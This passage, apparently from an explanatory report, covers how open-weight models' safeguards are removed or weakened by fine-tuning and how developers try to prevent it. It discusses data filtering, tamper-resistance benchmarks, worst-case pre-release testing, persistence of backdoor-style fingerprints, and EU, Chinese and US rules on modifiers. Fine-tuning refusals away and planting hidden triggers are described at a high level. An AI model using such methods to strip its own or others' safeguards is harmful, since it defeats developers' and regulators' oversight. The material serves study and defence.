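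The filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for technical terms on a blocklist, and about 92% pass without further checks. A small language model, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, then scores the rest and drops those that look hazardous. A hospital's page about hand-washing might mention pathogens several times, but the second stage should keep it. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

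The strictest version skipped the second stage and dropped every document that failed the first, about 8% of the pre-training data. Those documents must have included a lot of harmless scientific text, but the models' scores on general tests showed no clear decline.

Multiple-choice tests can exaggerate what a model knows. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the original biology test right, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On this version, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing.

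The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of biology text. The models substantially resisted even this, whereas safeguards added after pre-training have usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text didn't restore the knowledge either. The same training quickly undid a rival method called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous subjects.

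In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not much training. Each run took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which many people could afford. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data may be the bigger obstacle, because the research dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make. The expense would slow down an amateur more than a government laboratory.

The filtered models could still use the missing facts when someone supplied them, for example by putting a scientific abstract in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences in the study resisted every attack. The models were small and had no chat training, so the results may not apply to the largest systems.

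The amount of text a developer removes probably matters a lot. For gpt-oss, OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which has similar general ability but had no such cut, and found no visible effect on gpt-oss's biology scores. Half of a large dataset may still contain most of the facts, since many documents repeat each other. The comparison is weak evidence, though, because the two models may differ in other ways.

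O'Brien and colleagues tried teaching their models false biology in addition to filtering, and found no convincing benefit. Unlike Slocum and colleagues, whose documents all supported one claim, they rewrote each document separately, so the errors probably didn't form a coherent false account that a model could learn.

### Filtering out hacking skills

The Chinese company Moonshot AI took a similar approach to limiting hacking ability in October 2026. Before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and reinforcement training tasks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of the earlier Kimi K3, so the filtering did not cover the original pre-training data, and the model started with whatever K3 had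 learned from it.

Moonshot tested the models on finding and exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81.0%, so the cuts doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, K3, which had solved only 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). It scored a little below DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model, which solved 85.7%.

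The small effect makes sense if hacking ability comes largely from general coding skill. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model's ability to exploit flaws rose steadily as its general post-training increased, although nobody set out to teach it hacking. A programmer who can find and fix a flaw already knows much of what an attacker needs. Moonshot kept the ordinary coding data because the model would have been much less useful without it. Moonshot's comparison doesn't show how easily someone else could restore the missing 9.5 points by fine-tuning.

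### Why filtering does little against misleading text

Writing misleading text takes even more ordinary skills, such as summarising, translating, changing an article's tone and arguing for a position. Examples of these skills appear all over the web, whereas a hazardous laboratory technique may appear in only a tiny share of a model's training documents and be hard to infer from the rest. A developer who removed every example of these skills would not have a useful language model.

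A blocklist would also fail because a false report about a treaty, unlike text about dangerous viruses, contains no unusual words to filter on. It uses the same words as a true report, so a developer would have to know it was false to remove it.

Even perfect filtering of the training data would not stop an operator who supplies the falsehood. CopyCop's model, for example, did not need to be trained on the stories it rewrote. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models failed in much the same way when someone put the missing biology information in the prompt.

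O'Brien and colleagues review research in which models trained on data without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data, even after safety training. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as being rude or complying with requests. If so, a model that has never seen propaganda might be worse at recognising it, though this is an inference from experiments on toxicity and harmful requests, not political persuasion.

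Filtering known propaganda sites out of the training data should still make a model less likely to repeat their claims to ordinary users, as long as nobody later fine-tunes the model on that material.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can also try to make a model's refusals more durable. In one approach, they simulate an attacker's fine-tuning during safety training, check whether the model still refuses afterwards, and adjust the original weights so that it does. Other approaches disrupt the internal activity that leads to harmful answers. In principle, an outsider could still train the model for useful work but would struggle to remove its refusals.

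*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), led by the University of Waterloo and the nonprofit FAR.AI, is the broadest test of such defences. It subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering, some using only harmless training data and others deliberately targeting the safeguards. For each combination of model and method, software tried 40 settings and kept the most damaging result.

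They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, giving higher scores to answers that complied and were specific and convincing, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that the model answered 80% of the requests. They also discarded any result in which the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by more than a tenth. Without this rule, some of the models rated most harmful would have been too damaged to give useful help with anything.

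At least one method raised the harmfulness score of every model above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. In a more limited test of larger models, Llama 3 70B reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version, so greater size gave no protection.

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. The most successful defence reduced the worst score by 0.12, but the model lost much of its general ability. It scored about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the undefended model, and only 8 points of the drop came from answers in the wrong format.

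Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences to three models. No defence withstood all the methods while preserving the model's general ability.

The defences did better in a milder test, with short training and only 2% harmful data. With tuned settings, one defence cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but it only reduced Llama 3 8B's score from 0.56 to 0.41. One ready-made defended model scored 0.26 after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.35 for the undefended original. These defences may therefore be worthwhile against accidents and small amounts of bad data, even if they can't stop a determined person.

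The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes the 21 models as leading and raises the prospect of mass disinformation campaigns. But all of them have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and several are base models, which have few safeguards to lose. Many come from the same few families, so they aren't 21 independent cases. Mistral's chat model scored 0.64 before anyone changed it. The study is strong evidence that current defences fail in small open-weight models, but it tested how the models answered harmful requests, not whether anyone could use them to run a successful campaign.

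Casper and colleagues note that developers of defences often report that their methods withstand thousands of training steps or more, while outside testers usually break them within several hundred. They conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them sufficiently expensive and difficult.

### Testing the worst case before release

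If outsiders can remove the safeguards, testing only the model as released underestimates the risk. OpenAI therefore tested how dangerous it could make gpt-oss before releasing the original model in 2025. Wallace and colleagues simulated a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained one version to stop refusing harmful requests, and others to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking.

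The version trained to comply refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. The ordinary safety test had missed much of the model's ability in biology. On one biology test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the version trained for biology scored higher than human experts. That version remained well below the experts on tests that required finding errors in laboratory procedures.

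OpenAI then compared the modified gpt-oss with existing models, including its own o3, which it had already judged to be below its "High" danger level. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the modified model was slightly better than o3 on one and worse on the other three. On tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that anyone could already download. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the modified model did not reach the High level in biology, chemistry or hacking.

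OpenAI tested its own product, but the comparison with rivals was probably too tough on gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues didn't give the other open-weight models the same extra training, so the real gap between gpt-oss and those models may be smaller. A test in 2025 also can't include techniques that attackers invent later.

Such tests are rare. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no leading open-weight model other than gpt-oss whose developer had published one before release. The gpt-oss test covered only biology and hacking. To run an equivalent test for public information, a developer would fine-tune a model for persuasion or a political slant and measure its effect on people, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with Llama. This would require thousands of participants, but a large developer could easily afford it.

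### Checking a modified model for side effects

A company that fine-tunes a model for customer service or medical questions has a different problem. It isn't trying to do harm, but it may not notice that the model has become less accurate or acquired a slant. It can find out by testing the model before and after training, in this order:

1. Fix the baseline. Save the exact version of the original model, with the same instructions, settings and level of compression that the product will use. Write the test questions before training and keep them out of the training data.
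2. Test refusals with clearly harmful requests, and also with harmless ones that merely sound dangerous. A model that refuses everything is not safe in any useful sense.
3. Test accuracy with plain factual questions. Then ask some of them again with a wrong guess or an expression of sadness from the user, since this made the errors of warm models much worse.
4. Test the model's stance on subjects that have nothing to do with the training data, using the measures of ideological shift described earlier. Include neutral questions, such as ones about hobbies, to separate a change of opinion from a change of style.
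5. Test agreement with false beliefs. The prompts could come from imagined users who believe a conspiracy theory or plan to stop taking an important medicine.
6. Compare the results with limits chosen in advance, and adjust or reject the model if it exceeds them.

No single test can replace the others. For example, Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models would have passed the refusal test but failed the accuracy test.

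Developers should test the version people will use, in every language they will use it in, because compression or a change of language can bring back old behaviour, as happened with R1 1776. An AI judge can score most answers, but people should check a sample, because AI judges can score a change of format as a change in safety.

### How many questions are enough?

Suppose that the original model gets 10% of factual questions wrong and the fine-tuned one gets 14% wrong. The difference is 4 percentage points, but some of it could be due to the particular questions in the test. If each model answered its own set of n questions, the 95% margin of error is:

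margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, 0.10 and 0.14. With 1,000 questions per model, the margin is:

1.96 × √(0.00009 + 0.00012) ≈ 0.028

The margin of error is 2.8 points, so the interval around the 4-point difference runs from about 1.2 to 6.8 points. The increase is very probably real, though its size is uncertain. With only 100 questions per model, the margin grows to 9.0 points and the interval runs from −5.0 to 13.0, so the same difference could easily be chance.

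A small test that finds no clear difference is therefore not evidence of safety, because the 100-question result is also compatible with a 13-point rise in errors. If the true rise is 4 points, the chance of detecting it is about one in seven with 100 questions per model and about four in five with 1,000.

Giving both models the same questions makes the test sharper at no extra cost. Most questions are easy or hard for both models, so they reveal little about the effect of fine-tuning. The developer can concentrate on the questions where the results differ. Suppose that of 1,000 shared questions, 60 went from right to wrong after fine-tuning and 20 went from wrong to right. The difference is still 40 questions, or 4 points, but the margin is now:

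1.96 × √(60 + 20 − (60 − 20)²/1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 0.017

| Test | Increase in errors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 separate questions per model | 4 points | −5.0 to 13.0 |
| 1,000 separate questions per model | 4 points | 1.2 to 6.8 |
| The same 1,000 questions for both models | 4 points | 2.3 to 5.7 |

If the company had decided to accept a rise of at most 2 points, the paired test would be enough to reject the model. The unpaired test would not be enough to decide, because its interval includes values on both sides of the limit. Pairing helps more when the two models agree more often, so it could help less after heavy retraining.

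These intervals only account for chance in which questions were selected. Fraser and colleagues found that training the same model again with a different random seed can also change the result. Developers who retrain regularly should therefore test each new version instead of relying on the first result.

Testing many subjects at once also produces false alarms. If a developer checks ten subjects and nothing has changed, the chance that at least one shows a "significant" difference at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, assuming the tests are independent. Testing that subject again with new questions would usually show whether the difference is real.

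### Which adjustments work?

When a model fails the check, the developer can change the training data or the training method and try again. Several of the adjustments described earlier have helped in tests, but researchers have mostly tested each one against a single side effect.

Guo and colleagues' results favour adding a small number of safety examples to address lost refusals, and protecting the first few words of each answer also helps. Graham and colleagues countered a political slant more successfully with neutral data on other subjects than with balanced answers on the same subject. Paulo and colleagues found that removing only the worst training examples did little, so a developer whose data is wrong throughout needs a new dataset.

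Sometimes the best option is to avoid fine-tuning. A company can instead ask for a warm tone in the chatbot's instructions and let it look up new products. Developers need to repeat the whole check after any change, because there is little evidence on whether fixing one side effect causes another.

### Can anyone trace a modified model?

A before-and-after test requires access to both the original model and the modified one. Outsiders who come across a suspicious chatbot or website often don't know which model is behind it, so they need a mark or trace that survives modification.

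A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output. In one common design, the software that picks each word uses a secret key to split the vocabulary in half, differently for each word, and slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice the pattern, but someone with the key can count the favoured words. An unwatermarked text of 200 words should contain about 100 of them, give or take 14, so a text of that length with 140 almost certainly carries the watermark.

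Fine-tuning doesn't affect this kind of watermark, because the watermark is in the software rather than in the weights. For the same reason, it gives little protection in an open-weight model. Casper and colleagues point out that users can disable the special software, and anyone who runs the model with an ordinary program gets unmarked text.

Developers can build an identifying mark into a model's weights. One method adds a faint pattern of noise to the weights, which an investigator with a copy of the model can look for. Another trains the model to give an unusual answer to a secret prompt, which serves as a fingerprint. Every copy of the model contains the mark, but fine-tuning, merging and compression change the weights and could weaken it. Casper and colleagues cite surveys that report it is still difficult to make marks that are both hard to notice and hard to remove.

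Research on backdoors gives a rough idea of how long a secret-prompt fingerprint might last, because both rely on a planted response to an unusual input. In the *MetaBackdoor* experiment, the planted behaviour still worked about 40% of the time after fine-tuning on an unrelated task. If 20 secret prompts each had a 40% chance of working, the chance of at least one planted answer would be 1 − 0.6²⁰, or more than 99.99%. This assumes that the prompts fail independently, but one round of fine-tuning might erase them all. Someone who suspected a fingerprint could also try to remove it deliberately.

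Investigators can also identify a model's parent without a planted mark. Fine-tuned models usually keep most of their parent's structure, and Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently. Other researchers have reconstructed family trees of models from their weights alone. These methods should be more reliable after ordinary fine-tuning than a small planted signal, because they can use similarities across the entire model. They would be less useful for a model distilled from another model's answers, since the two need not share any weights.

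A developer can calculate a short code from a model's file and sign it cryptographically, so that anyone can confirm that a copy is genuine. Changing a single weight changes the code, so fine-tuning always breaks the match. The mismatch shows that someone has altered the file, but not how. To keep the history intact, each downstream developer would have to sign a new record that names the parent model and describes the change. Newer cryptographic methods can also prove that a developer followed a particular training process without revealing the data. Honest companies could use such records to check what they are building on, but the maker of an uncensored model can leave them out.

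A publisher can sign an article or photograph in much the same way. The signature shows who issued it and doesn't depend on the model, so fine-tuning can't damage it. But the signature is lost when someone copies the text to another site, and a missing signature proves nothing as long as most genuine articles lack one too.

Tracing a published article back to a modified model is the hardest case. Comparing weights requires the model's files, and using secret prompts requires access to prompt it. The researchers who studied CopyCop's French articles had neither, so they relied on how other models rewrote the text. A fingerprint in Llama would have helped them only if they could have prompted the model on Dougan's private server or obtained a copy of it.

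## Who is responsible for a modified model?

Most people who modify an AI model have no specific legal duty to check whether the change weakened its safeguards, made it less accurate or gave it a political slant. Under EU rules, a modifier takes on the duties of a model's maker only after far more extra training than it takes to remove refusals. China's official guidance describes the risks of modified models quite directly but does little to address them, and American law barely covers them. Someone who uses a modified model to deceive the public may still break other laws, but most of those laws apply equally to unmodified models.

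### Why rules for the original developer can fail

Governments have mostly aimed their AI rules at the companies that train foundation models, because these companies are few and well funded. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) explains how this approach can fail. Suppose a company trains its model to refuse requests about chemical weapons, as the law requires, and a downstream developer then fine-tunes the refusals away. The public then faces the same risk as if the company had not complied.

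A downstream developer can also make a model more capable than its maker expected. Williams and colleagues cite research by Davidson and colleagues on cheap ways to improve a finished model. Most of these methods raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

Neither the original developer nor the downstream developer can easily manage a modified model's risks alone. The original developer can't predict every modification, and the downstream developer often knows little about how the model was trained. Williams and colleagues found few verifiable cases in which a modification caused a specific harm, partly because people who report misuse rarely say whether anyone had modified the model.

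### Three options and their costs

One option is to regulate downstream developers directly, so that a regulator could act against the person who made a model dangerous. But there are many such developers. Microsoft's service for OpenAI models, which lets customers modify the models, grew from about 1,000 organisations to more than 18,000 during 2023. Compliance would cost a start-up proportionally more than a large company, and some developers would leave the market or ignore the rules. Others would try to comply but lack the access or skill to find out how their fine-tuning had changed the model.

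Governments could instead require the original developers to limit the risks of modification, for example by vetting customers, monitoring fine-tuning or testing what a modified version could do. This would keep the number of regulated companies small. But many of these measures don't work for open-weight models. A company might also respond by banning useful modifications or storing its customers' conversations for long periods, and a regulator would have no direct power over the person who made the harmful change.

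The third option is to add no new regulation and rely on voluntary guidance and on lawsuits after harm has occurred. This burdens honest developers the least. But many small developers would probably never read the guidance, and a victim would have to prove, usually without access to the developer's records, that the developer was careless and that this caused the harm. Lawsuits over misleading news would be especially hard, because a reader who believed a false article would first have to find out which model generated it.

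Williams and colleagues recommend guidance now, together with rules that require original developers to plan for modification. They recommend regulating downstream developers only if harms continue, and only those who modify an already regulated model. These developers would have to register if they knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards, or had other reasons to think the risk might have become unacceptable. They would then have to show that the risk was acceptable or that they had reduced it.

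This proposal would cover someone who deliberately removed a regulated model's refusals, however little computing power it took, but probably not a company that weakened the refusals by accident and never checked.

### When does a modifier become responsible in the EU?

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, a category that includes most foundation models. The Act recognises that fine-tuning can produce a new model, but doesn't specify when the person who did it becomes the provider. The European Commission (2025) addressed this in guidelines published that July. A modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which means the potential of the most capable models to cause harm on a large scale. As an indication of when this happens, the guidelines compare amounts of computing:

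compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model

A common estimate of training compute is 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens. Llama 3.1 8B took about 7.5 × 10²³ operations. Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens, about as much text as 75 novels, takes:

6 × 8 billion × 10 million = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations

That is less than a millionth of the original training. To pass one third, or 2.5 × 10²³ operations, the modifier would need:

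2.5 × 10²³ ÷ (6 × 8 billion) ≈ 5.2 trillion tokens

A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original compute can use a fixed threshold instead. For a model without systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, which a model of this size would reach by training on about 700 billion tokens. The example above is still 70,000 times too small to reach this threshold.

The compute used to modify a model therefore doesn't measure how much its safeguards or stance have changed. Guo and colleagues weakened this same model's refusals with a few thousand ordinary examples, and Graham and colleagues shifted GPT-4.1's political stance with far fewer. Merging models requires no training. If Davidson and colleagues are right, compute isn't even a reliable measure of changes in capability.

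The one-third test is only indicative, so the European Commission could in principle argue that a much smaller modification had significantly changed a model's systemic risk. But the Commission's *General FAQ* describes the rule more narrowly, as applying in exceptional circumstances and "specifically" when the modification passes the one-third threshold. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

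Even a modifier who passed the threshold would have few duties if the original model had no systemic risk. They would have to document the modification, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the new training data. They would not have to test the model's refusals, accuracy or political stance, and a free model under an open-source licence is exempt from most of the documentation. Some hobbyists may not count as providers at all, because the definition requires supplying a model in the course of a commercial activity.

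The rules are much stricter for models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A modifier who becomes the provider of such a model must notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its risks.

Responsibility is less clear when a model is modified through a fine-tuning service. According to the European Commission, whether the customer or the original company counts as having modified the model may depend on who controls the weights. That would often be the company that runs the service.

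Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that breach their duties under the Act up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models that were on the EU market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1, providers have until August 2027 to comply. The fines matter a lot to companies like Meta and OpenAI, but much less to someone like Orenguteng, whose retraining is very unlikely to have come near the threshold.

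### Why did the Commission choose compute?

The guidelines use this threshold because a modification this large will probably change the model significantly and use a lot of new data, which makes documentation and copyright more important. Another reason is that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a modification will affect systemic risk. The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same text takes more compute, so a single fixed number would treat modifiers of large and small models differently.

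The European Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the threshold. It describes the threshold as mainly forward-looking and may revise it. A low threshold would also have made thousands of small companies subject to regulation as providers, many of them for harmless work.

These are good reasons for using compute to decide who should document training data, but weaker reasons for using it to identify models whose behaviour has changed. Williams and colleagues' test of whether someone knowingly altered the safeguards addresses that problem more directly, although it is harder to apply than a count of training tokens.

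### Do labelling laws fill the gap?

The AI Act's labelling rules apply to AI systems, such as chatbots, and don't depend on how much anyone has modified the underlying model. A company that offers a text generator must mark its output in a way that software can detect. An organisation that publishes AI-written text to inform people about matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

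The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In May 2026, the European Parliament and EU governments agreed to give providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that users of open-weight models can avoid such marks. Labelling laws are therefore most useful for identifying text from companies that want to comply. Covert operators, such as those behind CopyCop, have a strong incentive to omit the labels.

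### China's guidance and binding rules

China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, which works under the country's internet regulator, has addressed modified models more openly. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls the committee's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. The framework, published in September 2025 in Chinese and English, warns that defects in a base model can spread and grow as other people fine-tune and deploy it. It also warns that open-source models will make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models".

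The proposed countermeasure is a single sentence calling for better assessment of how security flaws spread from foundation and open-source models. Sheehan and Singer call this unsatisfying. The proposal also does not specify who should do the assessing, and an assessment would not stop a criminal from training a malicious model.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) adds that people can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards and that nobody can repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders can't easily audit their safety rules and users can't adjust them. According to Tse and colleagues, TC260 wants model developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, specify prohibited uses and tell users what security responsibilities come with a downloaded model.

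The frameworks aren't binding, but they can influence companies. In an interview carried by 华侨网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Beijing legal scholar Wen Yuheng said that regulators can use version 3.0 as a yardstick when supervising companies. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards faster than the United States would.

China already has binding rules on some of these issues. Since September 2025, AI services have had to attach visible labels and hidden metadata to AI-generated content, including text. The 2023 measures on generative AI make companies that serve the Chinese public responsible for the data they use for pre-training and fine-tuning. A more detailed national standard for both kinds of data took effect in November 2025. Unlike the EU's test for modifiers, these data rules have no compute threshold.

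But the Chinese idea of harmful information includes political criticism. The 2023 measures require AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values" and ban content that undermines state power or damages the country's image. Sheehan and Singer say the main purpose of China's binding AI rules so far has been to control politically sensitive content. A company that offered the uncensored R1 1776 to the Chinese public would probably break these rules, but a model's strong slant towards the Communist Party would not.

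### American law and liability

Congress has passed no equivalent of the EU's rule for modifiers. State legislatures have been more active. Gomes cites a count in which 42 states introduced AI bills in 2025, but fewer than 10% of the tracked bills became law.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes compute that a developer adds by fine-tuning an existing model, so a company can't avoid the law by building on someone else's model. But Llama 3.1 8B was trained with only about 1/130 of the threshold, and ordinary fine-tuning would hardly change that.

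California's AI Transparency Act deals with modification more directly. A large AI company that licenses its system must require licensees to preserve the system's ability to add hidden labels. If it learns that a licensee has removed this ability, it has 96 hours to revoke the licence. From January 2027, websites that offer models for download may not knowingly offer a generative system that does not add the required labels. These labelling duties cover images, audio and video, but not AI-written articles.

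People can also sue over harm under general negligence law. Gomes points to the EU's revised Product Liability Directive as a way to hold businesses responsible for modified models. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats a business that substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer. It covers losses such as injury, property damage and destroyed data, so somebody injured by a modified medical chatbot's advice might have a claim. A voter who was merely misinformed would not.

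### Can licences and hosting platforms enforce limits?

A developer who releases a model can use the licence to restrict what others do with it. Partnership on AI (2024) notes that leading open models typically come with restrictions based on factors such as the number of users, their age or their location. Meta's Llama licence also prohibits using the models for disinformation. Other models come with fewer conditions, such as DeepSeek's R1, released under the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify it for any purpose.

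The EU guidelines encourage permissive licences. A licence that requires extra permission above a certain number of users doesn't count as open source, so the model's provider loses the open-source exemptions. Meta's licence has this requirement above 700 million monthly users. However, the European Commission does allow specific and proportionate restrictions on uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights.

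A developer can enforce a licence only against someone it can identify and sue. If CopyCop's operators use Llama, they are violating Meta's ban on disinformation, but Meta can't switch off a model on a private server in Moscow. Modified models uploaded to hosting platforms also don't reliably keep the original licence restrictions, according to research cited by Tse and colleagues.

Hosting platforms can act faster than a court. Hugging Face disabled access to GPT-4chan in 2022, soon after Yannic Kilcher released it. But the platform still hosts thousands of uncensored models, so it evidently doesn't remove a model just for answering requests that other models refuse. Copies also remain elsewhere after a platform takes a model down.

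Under the EU guidelines, a model's provider is the developer who uploads it, not the platform that hosts it. Williams and colleagues leave open whether platforms should have duties of their own. A modest option would be to require platforms to display each model's parent and licence. This would help honest developers see what they are building on, but anyone hiding a model's origin could still lie about it.

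### Should developers restrict open weights?

If nobody can control a model after its release, the remaining choice is whether to release the weights. Those who favour restrictions argue that a mistaken release can't be undone. The American telecommunications agency NTIA found that safeguards for hosted models, such as screening the data customers send, don't reliably work on open weights. One uncensored copy can also serve many people who lack the skill to make their own.

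Gomes argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restrictions could make matters worse by pushing people towards providers and underground channels with less oversight. Many countries would also become more dependent on foreign companies. The United States has about three quarters of the world's AI computing power in large clusters and China about 15%, so most governments can't train a leading model themselves. But they can adapt a downloaded model and run it on their own computers.

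The argument about dependence is convincing, but the evidence that restrictions increase risk is indirect. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted AI chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These examples show that people evade restrictions, but not that a ban on releasing weights would lead to more harm than the releases do.

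As an alternative, Gomes proposes building controls into AI chips. One rule would require chips to keep a signed record of any training run above a certain amount of compute. Gomes rightly criticises the EU's threshold because removing safeguards takes so little computing, but this rule could miss the same modifications. Older chips without the controls would also keep working for years.

Others look for a middle course. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends deciding how open each model should be according to demonstrated safety and the risks of the particular case. Tse and colleagues, from the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, work out a similar idea in more detail. Developers would judge a model by what a well-resourced attacker could turn it into, and by how well society could cope with the harm. They would then place it in one of three zones:

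- In the green zone, they release the weights with ordinary documentation and monitoring.
- In the yellow zone, they restrict the release or open access in stages.
- In the red zone, they postpone the release.

Z.AI, which develops open-weight models, used staged access for GLM-5.3 in 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model first, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Staged access gives defenders time to prepare before the release becomes permanent.

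The framework lists large-scale persuasion and manipulation among its unacceptable outcomes, along with biological and cyber attacks. Yet it recommends lighter measures for models well below the frontier, and rewriting propaganda doesn't require a leading model. CopyCop's operators probably use a model released in 2024, which restrictions on future models would not take away. The case for restriction is much stronger for abilities that no existing open model has.

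### Who decides what counts as a political fault?

A law that made developers responsible for a model's political slant would require someone to decide which opinions are acceptable. China's rules show how a government can use that power to protect itself from criticism. There is also no neutral baseline. The original GPT-4.1 already leans left, so a modification that made it more balanced would count as a rightward shift, although many people would call it an improvement.

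In the United States, a ban on slanted models would probably violate the constitutional protection of free speech. In October 2024, a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive AI-made election content on these grounds. A ban on slanted models would be even harder to defend than the California law, because a slanted answer need not contain anything false. A political party or think tank also has a legitimate interest in a chatbot that argues for its views.

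This objection is much weaker when the slant is hidden. A company that buys a model for customer service may reasonably want to know that its training data came from a campaign group. A disclosure rule could require commercial developers to name the parent model, describe the training data and report how they tested the modified model, without specifying which political views are acceptable. American courts are generally more willing to accept requirements to disclose plain facts about a product than limits on what people may publish. An official "bias score" would be riskier, since whoever chose the questions could influence the score.

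Covert propagandists would ignore a disclosure rule, but governments can act against conduct such as forging documents or secretly working for a foreign intelligence agency without judging the propagandists' opinions or models. In December 2024, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, the Moscow think tank behind the CopyCop network. The network still set up hundreds of new websites the following year.
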